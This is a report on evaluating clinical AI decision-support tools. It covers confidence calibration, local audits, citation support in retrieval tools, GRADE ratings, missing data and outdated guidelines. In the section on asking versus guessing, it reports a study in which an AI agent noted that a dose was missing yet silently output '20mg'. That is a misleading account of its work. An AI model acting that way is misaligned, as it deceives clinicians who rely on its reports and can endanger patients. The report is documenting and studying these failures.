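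Dolphin and Knowles's finding about discrimination is more worrying, because the models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and barely varied from case to case. Its correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a dermatologist would miss many of those that dermatologists find difficult. The study did not include the vendors' flagship models, which might do better.

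Image models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares two models for classifying chest X-rays for COVID-19. BioMedCLIP was 84% accurate with an average confidence of 95%, while MedCLIP was 79% accurate with an average confidence of 50%. A hospital that lowered every model's confidence as a precaution would make MedCLIP even more underconfident.

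### How far exam questions represent clinical work

Most of these results come from exam questions, which are useful for comparing models because they have agreed answers. But exam questions differ from clinical work in ways that probably make models look better calibrated than they would be on a ward.

An exam question contains the information needed to answer it and includes a correct option, whereas a patient's record may lack the decisive fact, such as a new prescription for ritonavir, and doesn't come with four possible diagnoses to choose from. Clinical advice can also be partly right, such as the right drug at the wrong dose. Exam collections like MedMCQA are public, so a model may have been trained on some of the questions.

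The mix of cases also differs. Boie and colleagues gave each specialty the same weight, whereas a clinic might see mostly one kind of patient. A model whose confidence is accurate on exam questions could still be overconfident about that clinic's patients.

Some studies are closer to clinical practice. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured calibration on questions about real patient records, but the models still chose from fixed options and looked up facts rather than recommending treatment. Rothaus and colleagues compared software with real treatment decisions, but only at one center and for one disease. Exam results can help a hospital decide which models to try, but they don't show how often advice marked "high" confidence will be right for its own patients.

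### Checking a system locally

A hospital can do its own audit by running the software for a period without showing clinicians the output. The audit should include every eligible patient in that period, and the hospital should choose the standard of correctness before seeing any results. As in the retinal study, the experts who settle disagreements should not know what the software recommended. They should also check a random sample of agreements.

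The number of cases needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. A hospital needs about 140 recommendations with that label to estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within five percentage points either way, and about 370 if the accuracy is around 60%. Hospital B had only 100, which was enough to show that 92% was wrong but not to find an accurate replacement.

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) gives a common rule of thumb of at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. An event is the outcome the model predicts, such as a death, and the nearest equivalent in this kind of audit is a wrong recommendation. If 8% of "high" recommendations are wrong, a hospital would need to check 1,250 of them to find 100 errors. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley et al.) advises against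 such rules and suggests calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting.

The hospital should then repeat the reliability table for groups that might differ, such as sites, scanners, age groups and ethnic groups. It should also split the results by what the software recommended. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) tested diagnosis by LLMs and found that the models were systematically more confident when classifying patients as healthy than as sick. An overall table could hide this difference, which matters because wrongly classifying a patient as healthy can be the more dangerous mistake.

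Small groups give uncertain results, and checking many groups produces false alarms. If a hospital checks a well-calibrated system in 20 groups, about one group will fall outside its 95% interval by chance. A surprising result in one group is a reason to collect more cases before changing anything, unless the possible harm is serious enough to justify acting immediately.

If the stated figures are wrong, the hospital or the supplier can recalibrate them. The simplest method is to re-estimate the intercept, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* describes researchers doing this after testing a model for assessing sick children at two Kenyan hospitals, first separately and then together. Re-estimating the slope as well can correct figures that are too extreme or too moderate, but it needs more data. Either way,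 the hospital should test the new figures on patients whose results it did not use to calculate them.

At hospital B, recalibration would change "high (92%)" to about 60%. Under the previous section's cut-offs, "low" means anything below 70%, so even the top of the interval would be "low". That would stop the label from misleading doctors, but it wouldn't show them which 40 of the 100 recommendations were wrong. The hospital would still have to find out why the software does so much worse there, and might decide not to use it.

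### When the supplier changes the model

An audit applies only to the software version the hospital tested. An update can make the confidence levels unreliable even if it improves the answers. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) reports on two medical image-and-text models after reinforcement training, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. One gave 100% confidence for 1,060 of 1,061 cases, and the other did so for all 1,061. A hospital that withheld recommendations with confidence below 90% would have withheld at most one.

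A confidence level also needs a new check when the prompt changes, even if the model is the same. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the models' average confidence by about 14%, and adding a specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. Accuracy may not rise by the same amount.

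The format of a confidence statement can also change. Senoglu and colleagues found that when a model was trained without one of their safeguards, about 22% of its confidence statements came out as fractions, words or numbers on a different scale. A program that expected a single digit could misread these or show nothing.

A hospital can prepare for updates by keeping a set of past cases with settled answers. When a new version arrives, the hospital can run both versions on these cases and compare their answers, confidence levels and format. It has to redo the reliability table, the subgroup results, the recalibration and any cut-off for withholding advice, but the experts only have to repeat their work if the guidelines have changed. The hospital also needs a sample of new cases, because the stored ones may no longer resemble current patients.

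A hospital can recheck the confidence level only if it knows that the model or the prompt has changed. Rothaus and colleagues tested a locked version of the retinal software, but a supplier that runs an LLM on its own servers could replace the model without the hospital noticing. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give advance notice of such changes. Until the new version has passed the check, the hospital can keep the old one or hide the confidence level.

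## Evidence: sources, their strength and whether they support the advice

The evidence field for the apixaban recommendation names two sources, the US drug label and the ARISTOTLE trial. A doctor needs to know whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim attached to it, and how strong its research is. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, draws similar distinctions and notes that an ordinary citation list often shows only that the sources exist, and doesn't always show that reliably.

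A source supports a claim only if it establishes that claim, and covering the same subject isn't enough. ARISTOTLE is a real, large, randomized trial that compared apixaban with warfarin. It supports choosing apixaban and following the label's dosing rule, but it doesn't establish that 5 mg is better than 2.5 mg for this patient, because it didn't compare those doses in people who meet one of the label's three criteria.

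### From search to citation

Many clinical LLM tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the LLM passages to answer from. Developers first cut the documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. CORA, the dermatology tool that Chanda and colleagues built, then works in four steps:

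1. **Search.** An LLM plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The program fetches the 50 passages with the closest embeddings. If the LLM judges them insufficient, it rewords the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
2. **Rank.** Another model scores the passages for relevance and keeps the best ten.
3. **Answer.** The LLM that writes the answer receives the ten numbered passages, with an instruction to use nothing else.
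4. **Cite.** The same LLM lists the numbers of the passages it used.

Any of these steps can produce a citation that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. A search by meaning may return a passage about apixaban after a hip replacement for a question about apixaban for atrial fibrillation, although the usual doses differ. Splitting a document into passages can separate a dose from the sentence that limits it to certain patients. The ranking model puts passages that match the question first, whether or not they answer it. The LLM may add a detail it learned in training to a sentence, then cite a passage that supports only the rest of the sentence.

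Sometimes the collection doesn't contain the answer, or the search doesn't find it. CORA found passages it rated as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn the user when the search was weak.

### Citations added after the answer

A tool can also write its answer first, then search for sources using each sentence as a query. This may find a closer match for each claim than one search for the whole question. But the search looks for documents that resemble the sentence, and if nothing in the collection establishes the claim, the tool may attach the nearest match anyway. For example, a search for "apixaban 5 mg is the right dose at 79 years and 58 kg" could easily return ARISTOTLE.

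In the crudest method, the LLM writes its references from memory, without searching. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions this way in seven citation formats. In three common medical formats, 61% to 83% of the references matched an article in PubMed, the main index of medical research, compared with about half in two formats from other fields.

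When the models were asked for PubMed ID numbers alone, every number they gave matched an article. PubMed assigns these numbers in sequence, so a made-up number usually belongs to some article. But 86% of the articles GPT-5 cited this way did not support the claim, and neither did 96% of GPT-4o's. A working link is therefore weak evidence that the cited article supports the claim. Even in the ordinary formats, roughly half of the existing articles did not support the claim, with partial support counted as support.

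Invented references are much rarer when an AI tool searches for sources. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found none in cardiology searches that asked for up to ten references. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, checked 4,863 citations and could not trace 0.7% of them. Of those it could trace, 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for.

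### How often sources support the claims

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven LLMs on 800 medical questions. Its program, SourceCheckup, splits each response into statements and uses an LLM to check whether the cited web pages support each statement. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

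These figures depend heavily on whether they count statements or whole answers. Suppose sources support 90% of a tool's statements and each answer contains six statements. If the errors are independent, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the answers are fully supported.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, examined Google's AI Overviews, the LLM-written summaries above ordinary search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages did. Overviews lacked citations more often for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for those classed as low-risk (6.4%).

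CORA answers these questions from a dermatology textbook and 72 practice guidelines, which are better sources than much of what is on the web. But physicians judged that only 60.6% of the passages it cited supported its answers. Of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, 80.2% had at least one cited passage that supported the answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when it had a supporting passage and 65.8% when it had none.

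Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between citation support and accuracy. The sources may explain the difference, because an LLM that faithfully summarizes a poor web page will repeat its mistakes. The studies also measured accuracy differently, one with exam questions and the other with physicians' marking criteria. Even in CORA's case, citation support does not guarantee accuracy, and physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer were less likely to resist that answer.

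### Exact quotes that cover only part of a claim

Showing the exact passage saves the doctor from searching a long guideline. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 LLMs could quote supporting passages when answering 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines. Every model received the same guideline sections and was asked for a word-for-word quote after each claim. A program checked whether the quote was in the guideline, and an LLM judged whether it supported the whole claim.

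The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of all the claims each model made. The last column adds claims whose missing support the judge found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Genuine quote | Quote supports at least part | Quote supports everything | Full support in the quote or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
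| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always gave a genuine quote, but most of its quotes didn't cover everything in the claim. In one answer it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day "from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The quote gave the drug, dose and purpose, but not when to start. A doctor who saw a genuine quote about the right drug could easily assume it covered the timing too.

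Most failures were additions like this one. Fewer overstated the strength of a recommendation, applied it to too many patients, or presented an association as a cause. Explicitly asking for quotes that cover every point improved most models' results but did not eliminate the failures. The test conditions were also favorable, because GPT-4o-mini generated the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers.

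The same problem arises when the evidence is the patient's own record. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) separately measures whether a cited record exists and whether it supports the claim. To count as support, the record must belong to the right patient and hospital visit, and its timing must fit the claim. A creatinine of 1.4 from last year is a real result, but it doesn't support a claim about kidney function today.

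### The search tools clinicians use

OpenEvidence is a RAG tool that answers clinical questions with citations. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found eleven evaluations of the tool and called the evidence heterogeneous. According to the review, the tool's maker reports that about 400,000 US physicians consult it daily.

OpenEvidence does well at citing sources that exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations from 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that OpenEvidence was the only AI tool that returned no invented references. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the claims. According to a notice from the library association WHSLA, *Article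 of Interest* (2026), a pharmacy study by Paije Wilson and four colleagues found inaccuracies in how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources, but the notice gives no error rate.

The largest comparison measured which answers physicians preferred. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared the answers that OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave to 620 real questions, without knowing which system had written which. OpenEvidence had its biggest lead on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points.

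In the main analysis behind that result, the physicians saw the text of the answers without the citations, so they judged source quality from whatever the text mentioned. A smaller group who saw the citations gave similar ratings. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company generated and emailed the surveys, although OpenEvidence still led on questions from elsewhere. None of these studies reports what share of OpenEvidence's claims its citations support, which is the figure a hospital would most want.

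### How people and programs judge support

The usual method is to split an answer into claims and check whether each claim's source establishes it. Studies define partial support differently. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers counted a source as "partially supported" even if it supported only the broader topic. Zhang and colleagues required a quote to support at least one point of the claim. The two studies' percentages of "partial support" are therefore not comparable.

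Trained people often disagree as well. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators to grade 100 pairs of claims and abstracts, then discuss their differences. With the grades simplified to support, contradiction or neither, each annotator's first judgments matched the final consensus on 73 to 78 pairs, while the labels from a panel of LLMs matched it on 87.

Agreement was higher for the short quotes that Zhang and colleagues used. Two members of the research team labeled 70 cases without seeing the LLM's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85 between the two people, and 0.86 and 0.81 between each of them and the LLM. A check by people outside the team would be useful.

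Longer documents seem harder to judge. The program that Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements (kappa 0.61). In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support and the program did not, so the program's raw results underestimated support. The 56.7% figure is corrected for this kind of error.

A simple correction works as follows. Suppose sources support 800 of 1,000 claims, and a checker gets 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported claims right. It accepts 720 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones, so it reports 74% support instead of 80%. If p is the true rate, then

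0.74 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.80. The correction fixes the average but can't identify the 20 bad citations that passed, or the 80 good ones among the 260 that the checker rejected.

The choice of checker also affects the result. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of traceable citations failed to support the claim according to one LLM, and 10.6% according to another. Many checkers read only the title and abstract, so they can miss support in the full paper. LLMs are worse substitutes for physicians in judging overall quality. When Feng and colleagues had three LLMs repeat the physicians' comparisons, the LLMs generally agreed on the best system but ranked the others quite differently.

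### GRADE and the strength of research

A source can be real and fully support a claim but still report weak research. Many guideline panels rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. The panel gives each outcome, such as strokes or major bleeding, its own rating based on all the relevant studies.

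Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel can lower the rating for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws in their design or conduct.
- **Inconsistency:** their results differ without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence interval is too wide to settle the decision.
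- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left unfavorable results unpublished.

AVERROES had a wide confidence interval for major bleeding on apixaban compared with aspirin, so a panel could reasonably lower the evidence rating for imprecision. A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

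Panels judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. They call a recommendation strong or weak (some say "conditional") after considering that certainty, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and costs. Strong recommendations usually rest on evidence of high or moderate certainty, but not always.

The 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines strongly recommend giving antimicrobials immediately, ideally within an hour, to adults with a high likelihood of sepsis. For patients who are not in shock, the panel rated the supporting evidence as very low quality. GRADE allows strong recommendations on such evidence in life-threatening situations, where waiting for better evidence could lead to deaths.

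Software that reads this guideline could state 98% confidence in its advice and be perfectly calibrated, if "correct" means agreeing with the guideline. That 98% would not be the chance that the one-hour target helps the patient. A doctor with a good reason to wait, such as the patient's history of severe antibiotic allergy, would want to see "strong recommendation, very low certainty" beside the 98%.

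Not every guideline uses GRADE. The American Heart Association has its own classes and letters, so the software should name the scale as well as the rating. An automated checker such as Med-V1 doesn't supply that rating, because it checks whether an article agrees with a claim but not how good the study was.

Guidelines can also misreport their sources. Jin and colleagues ran their checker on about 57,000 cited statements in guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the cited article. Two people reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed the contradiction in 32. If that sample is typical, roughly 1.5% of all the statements contradict the article they cite. More than half of the confirmed errors concerned how well a treatment works.

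### What a source cannot show

Even strong, accurately cited research may not apply to the patient. ARISTOTLE was a large randomized trial, but it excluded people with severe kidney disease, which the 79-year-old would have if they later needed dialysis. The software has to compare the patient with the people in the study, and a citation alone does not show that it has done so.

Citations also can't show what the software left out. For example, one claim in Jin and colleagues' training data is that aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants more than another drug, aminocaproic acid. One article supports the claim, while another reports the least blood loss with aminocaproic acid. An answer that cited only the favorable article would pass a check of citation support. Such selective citation can be unintentional. CORA keeps ten passages, so a contrary study ranked eleventh never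 reaches the LLM that writes the answer. Searching for sources after writing the answer makes selective citation more likely, because each query already contains the conclusion. A long list of sources offers little protection because, as *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* warns, sources can agree because they share the same underlying evidence or biases.

A citation also doesn't prove that the source produced the answer. GPT-5 answered 92.7% of CORA's multiple-choice questions correctly without any passages and 93.0% with them, so it could have answered nearly all of them from memory and still cited the passages. Developers can test this by altering the source. For example, if the apixaban patient has turned 80 and still weighs 58 kg, the label's dose is 2.5 mg. Changing the weight cutoff in the software's copy of the label from 60 kg to 50 kg should change the advice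 to 5 mg, and if it doesn't, the software isn't following the passage it cites.

### A usable evidence field

The evidence field needs more than the names of sources. For the apixaban recommendation, it could contain the following:

| Item | What the field should show | For the 79-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | The words that establish the advice, with a link to their place in the source | The label's standard dose and two-of-three rule, section 2.1 |
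| Type of study | Design, comparison and size | ARISTOTLE: double-blind randomized trial against warfarin; no comparison of 5 mg with 2.5 mg |
| Certainty rating | The rating, the outcome it applies to, the scale and who gave it | None in the label; "not rated" unless a guideline supplies one |
| Fit to the patient | Important similarities and differences | Same dosing rule as in the trial; the patient meets one criterion, if the recorded weight is still right |
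| Contrary evidence | Less favorable results, and where and when the software searched | AVERROES: possibly more major bleeding than with aspirin |

The software should copy the certainty rating from a named panel, because an LLM can easily write "moderate certainty" when nobody has assessed the studies. If no panel has rated the evidence, "Not rated" is more useful because it tells the doctor that the evidence still needs to be judged. The software should also search separately for contrary evidence, such as studies in which the treatment didn't help or caused harm. "None found" means little unless the field also shows what the software searched. The field should also give each source's version or date, since even a real source may be out of date or retracted.

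Five items are a lot to read during a consultation, so the software should show the quoted passage and any serious mismatch with the patient immediately, and the rest on request. It could also highlight any words in the advice that the passage doesn't cover. In the aspirin example, it would highlight "from 12 weeks' gestation", so the doctor would know which detail to look up.

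## Assumptions, missing information and the age of the data

A sound dosing rule can still give the wrong dose if its inputs are wrong. The apixaban software needs the patient's age, weight and creatinine, and it also relies on unconfirmed assumptions, such as that the patient is not taking ritonavir. The assumptions and data recency fields overlap, because using a 14-month-old weight means assuming that the patient still weighs about the same.

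### Four kinds of assumption

| Subject of the assumption | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Takes no other drug that affects apixaban; for a younger woman, is not pregnant | Ask the patient |
| A missing value | Creatinine is normal, because the record has no result | Order the test |
| The population | The system suits patients like this one | Compare the patient with those in the validation study |
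| The predicted quantity | The number stands for what the clinician cares about | Find out what the developer trained the model to predict |

Most assumptions about the patient take a clinician a minute to check, but there are too many to list. The field should contain only those that would change the advice if they were false. For apixaban, it should state the assumption that the patient is not taking ritonavir, but it can leave out blood group.

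Software can partly check its assumptions about the population by comparing a patient's age, diagnosis and test results with the ranges in its training data. This would detect when a child's data is entered into a model for adults, but not when the patient differs in a way that the record doesn't show, such as frailty.

Assumptions about the predicted quantity are the hardest for a clinician to notice. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. But the health system in the study spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients,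 so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit of its predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong. A line such as "Predicts: cost of care next year. Used here as: need for care" would at least have let a clinician question the use of cost as a stand-in for need.

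### How a risk model fills a gap

Most risk formulas can't run with an empty input, so the software has to fill it in. The simplest substitute is the average or a normal value. A score made of yes-or-no items often treats a blank as "no". In CHADS2, the stroke risk score, a previous stroke adds two points, enough by itself to reach the usual high-risk threshold, but the patient gets zero points for it if nobody recorded the stroke.

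Suppose a model predicts kidney injury after a scan, and a hospital gives preventive fluids to patients whose risk is above 20%. For one patient, creatinine is missing. The other inputs bring the log-odds to −3, and each 1 mg/dL of creatinine adds 1. The software fills in an average creatinine of 1.0:

log-odds = −3 + 1.0 = −2, or a risk of 12%

The patient gets no fluids. If the true creatinine is 2.0, the log-odds are −1 and the risk is 27%, so the patient should have had fluids.

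A more careful method is multiple imputation. The software uses the patient's other data to generate several plausible creatinine values, runs the model on each, and combines the results. This gives a better estimate than filling in a single average value and shows how much the risk depends on the missing test. It still relies on the patient resembling others with similar data.

Some models treat "not measured" as information in its own right. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so patients without one are healthier on average, and a model can learn this. The pattern breaks if the hospital adds lactate to its routine admission tests. LLMs can make the same inference in words. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) 

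includes a response in which an LLM, estimating a patient's risk of death after the researchers had added an instruction to steer its reasoning, wrote that missing oxygen and white-cell measurements "may reflect clinical stability" and counted this in the patient's favor. If the laboratory was merely running late, the delay would have made the patient look healthier.

The FDA recommends telling the clinician that a value is missing. She also needs to know what the software used instead and whether another plausible value would change the advice. For the scan patient, the field could contain this:

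> Creatinine missing; 1.0 mg/dL assumed. Risk 12% (9% to 27% for creatinine between 0.7 and 2.0). Above about 1.6, preventive fluids recommended.

### When a missing value makes no difference

Missing information doesn't always affect the conclusion. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) calls a case determinable if no possible value of the missing items could change the conclusion. For a score, the software calculates the lowest and highest totals the patient could have. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the case is determinable.

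In CHADS2, an 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points and is at high risk whatever else is missing. A patient with hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could have one to four points, so the software needs more information.

The same reasoning applies to the apixaban dose. If the 79-year-old weighs 58 kg and has no creatinine result, the patient meets one or two of the label's criteria, so the dose could be 5 mg or 2.5 mg. At 75 kg, the patient meets at most one criterion, so the dose is 5 mg whatever the creatinine. A doctor may still want the test for other reasons, but the software doesn't have to withhold the dose.

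LLMs often get this judgment wrong. Watanabe and colleagues used 15 clinical scores to build pairs of cases, one determinable and one not, and asked five models to pick the determinable one. Without extended reasoning, the models chose wrongly in 34% to 43% of the original 120 pairs, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With reasoning on, the error rate fell to between 2% and 20%.

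The team then added one relevant fact to the undeterminable case without making it determinable. Error rates rose for every model. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 12.5% to 23.3% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, which is only four more errors and could be chance. Evidently, an LLM can treat a record with many relevant facts as complete even when the decisive one is missing. For a published score or dosing rule, ordinary code can calculate the lowest and highest possible totals without this problem.

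### Asking, stating an assumption or guessing

An LLM that lacks a fact can ask for it, answer with a stated assumption, or guess without saying so. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes an example of a silent guess. An AI agent had to find a drug dose in a physician's order. It correctly wrote in its log that the order contained no dose and that it could not choose between 15 mg and 20 mg. Its code then returned "20mg", the usual adult dose. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have taken it for the prescribed dose.

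*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) traced many errors to a subtler form of guessing, in which models assumed plausible values for missing information and ignored unlikely ones. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested LLMs on 230 questions about over-the-counter medicines. They did worst when dosing information was missing, with an average accuracy of 43.4% (range 19.4% to 77.8%), although there were few such questions.

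A model should become less certain when a decisive fact is missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using an LLM to remove key details from medical exam questions. Removing them affected most models' uncertainty much less than adding an explicit option to abstain did. Developers should therefore include "not enough information" among the permitted outputs rather than rely on an LLM to report missing information unprompted.

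In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models a choice between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. They showed the models 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, without revealing how much was missing. In 137 of the 200 case versions, at least two models chose different actions. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases with three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in 80% of cases with a quarter of the evidence, but also in half of the cases with all the evidence.

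Asking for a fact of its choice didn't clearly help Qwen. It made a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it chose the extra fact, compared with 57% when the fact was chosen at random. It was correct in 44% of cases, compared with 38%. Neither difference was conclusive, and about a third of its diagnoses were wrong in both conditions. The study has no standard for when a model should ask, and it ran GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off, so the study is better evidence that models differ than of which one behaves best.

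In *MedClarify* (2026), hiding one category of information at a time, such as laboratory tests or medical history, lowered Llama-3.3-70B's diagnostic accuracy. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) proposes a separate program that identifies which missing fact would best distinguish the remaining possibilities and requests it before the LLM answers.

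The assumptions field requires a model to answer and state what its answer assumes. Neither Yang and Wu nor Machcha and colleagues gave models that option, so their results don't show how reliably LLMs would do this.

### Testing a list of assumptions

An LLM's list of its assumptions is generated text, like its stated confidence. The list may include facts that had no effect on the advice and omit others that did, and readers can't detect this by reading the list more carefully.

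A developer can test the list of assumptions by changing one fact and running the case again. If the apixaban software lists "no drug that raises apixaban levels", the developer can add ritonavir to the record, and the dose should fall from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. The developer should also test facts that are not on the list, for example by adding a prosthetic heart valve.

| | Advice changes | Advice stays the same |
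|---|---|---|
| Fact is on the list | The advice depends on it, as stated | The advice may ignore it |
| Fact is not on the list | The list is incomplete | No problem found |

Because LLM answers vary between runs, the developer should run each version of the record several times and include a change that should make no difference, such as a different home town. The altered record must also be plausible, because a pregnant 79-year-old would instead test how the software handles errors in the record.

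*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) used such pairs to test 28 LLMs on drug-safety rules. The models did consistently worse on the pairs than on fixed questions about the same kind of rule, so a good score on fixed questions is weak evidence that a model will respond when a patient's details change.

One of its examples uses a rule to reduce the dose of tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Clearance is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. The patient's clearance was 52 mL/min, so the rule didn't apply. The model first identified the right answer, then recommended a lower dose anyway because of a general concern about tramadol building up. An assumptions list that mentioned reduced kidney function would have looked sensible without revealing this mistake.

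### Three dates

The data recency field needs up to three dates, because each can be out of date when the others are not.

| Date | For the apixaban recommendation | What may have changed since |
|---|---|---|
| When someone measured the patient | Weight: 14 months ago. Creatinine: nine days ago | The patient |
| Version of the guideline or drug label | US label, revised April 2025 | The official advice |
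| End of the model's training data | Needed if an LLM or statistical model contributed; not for a program that only applies the label | Research, practice and the mix of patients |

Software marked "last updated yesterday" could still be using an old drug label and an even older record of the patient's weight. The dates in a patient's record can also mislead. If a nurse copies last year's weight into today's note, the software may treat it as a new measurement.

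An LLM that searches the current literature still has a training cutoff. Searching adds passages to the prompt but doesn't change the model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training. The LLM uses that older knowledge to word the search, choose between conflicting passages and fill in whatever it didn't look up. It might retrieve the latest apixaban label but never search for an interaction with a drug released after its training ended. The index it searches also has a cutoff, since one built in June can't return a guideline published in July.

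### Superseded guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested what LLMs do when official advice has changed. They used LLMs to extract the changes between successive versions of guidelines and write 721 multiple-choice questions about them, so some questions may be faulty. Each question offered the current advice, the superseded advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". Without search tools, GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the current advice 55% of the time and the superseded advice 25% of the time.

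Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text than older, widely cited ones. A guideline published a year before the cutoff may therefore be poorly represented in the model, so a doctor can't assume the model's knowledge is complete up to the cutoff.

Across two models and two search tools, adding search raised accuracy for current advice by at most 5.6 percentage points and at worst lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the software found the right guideline but also retrieved web documents that conflicted with it, and Guan and colleagues think this conflict led to the wrong answer.

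Retrieval seems more useful when the model can't have learned the answer in training. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA on dermatology case reports published after the models' training cutoffs. Retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points on these cases, compared with 0.3 on older exam questions. Gemma 3, a weaker model, gained 22.7 points on the new cases and 8.6 on the old questions. The new cases required written answers, while the old questions were multiple choice, so the age of the material may not explain the whole difference.

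LLMs are also poor at identifying when medical advice was current. Guan and colleagues took guidelines with one old and one new version and asked LLMs, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each version's advice was current. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases. Software should therefore copy the version date from the document and never use an LLM to generate it.

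### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it finds serious errors or misconduct, but copies of the paper and discussions of its findings remain in circulation and in training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. Their answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract. An LLM's statement that a paper has not been retracted is therefore very weak evidence.

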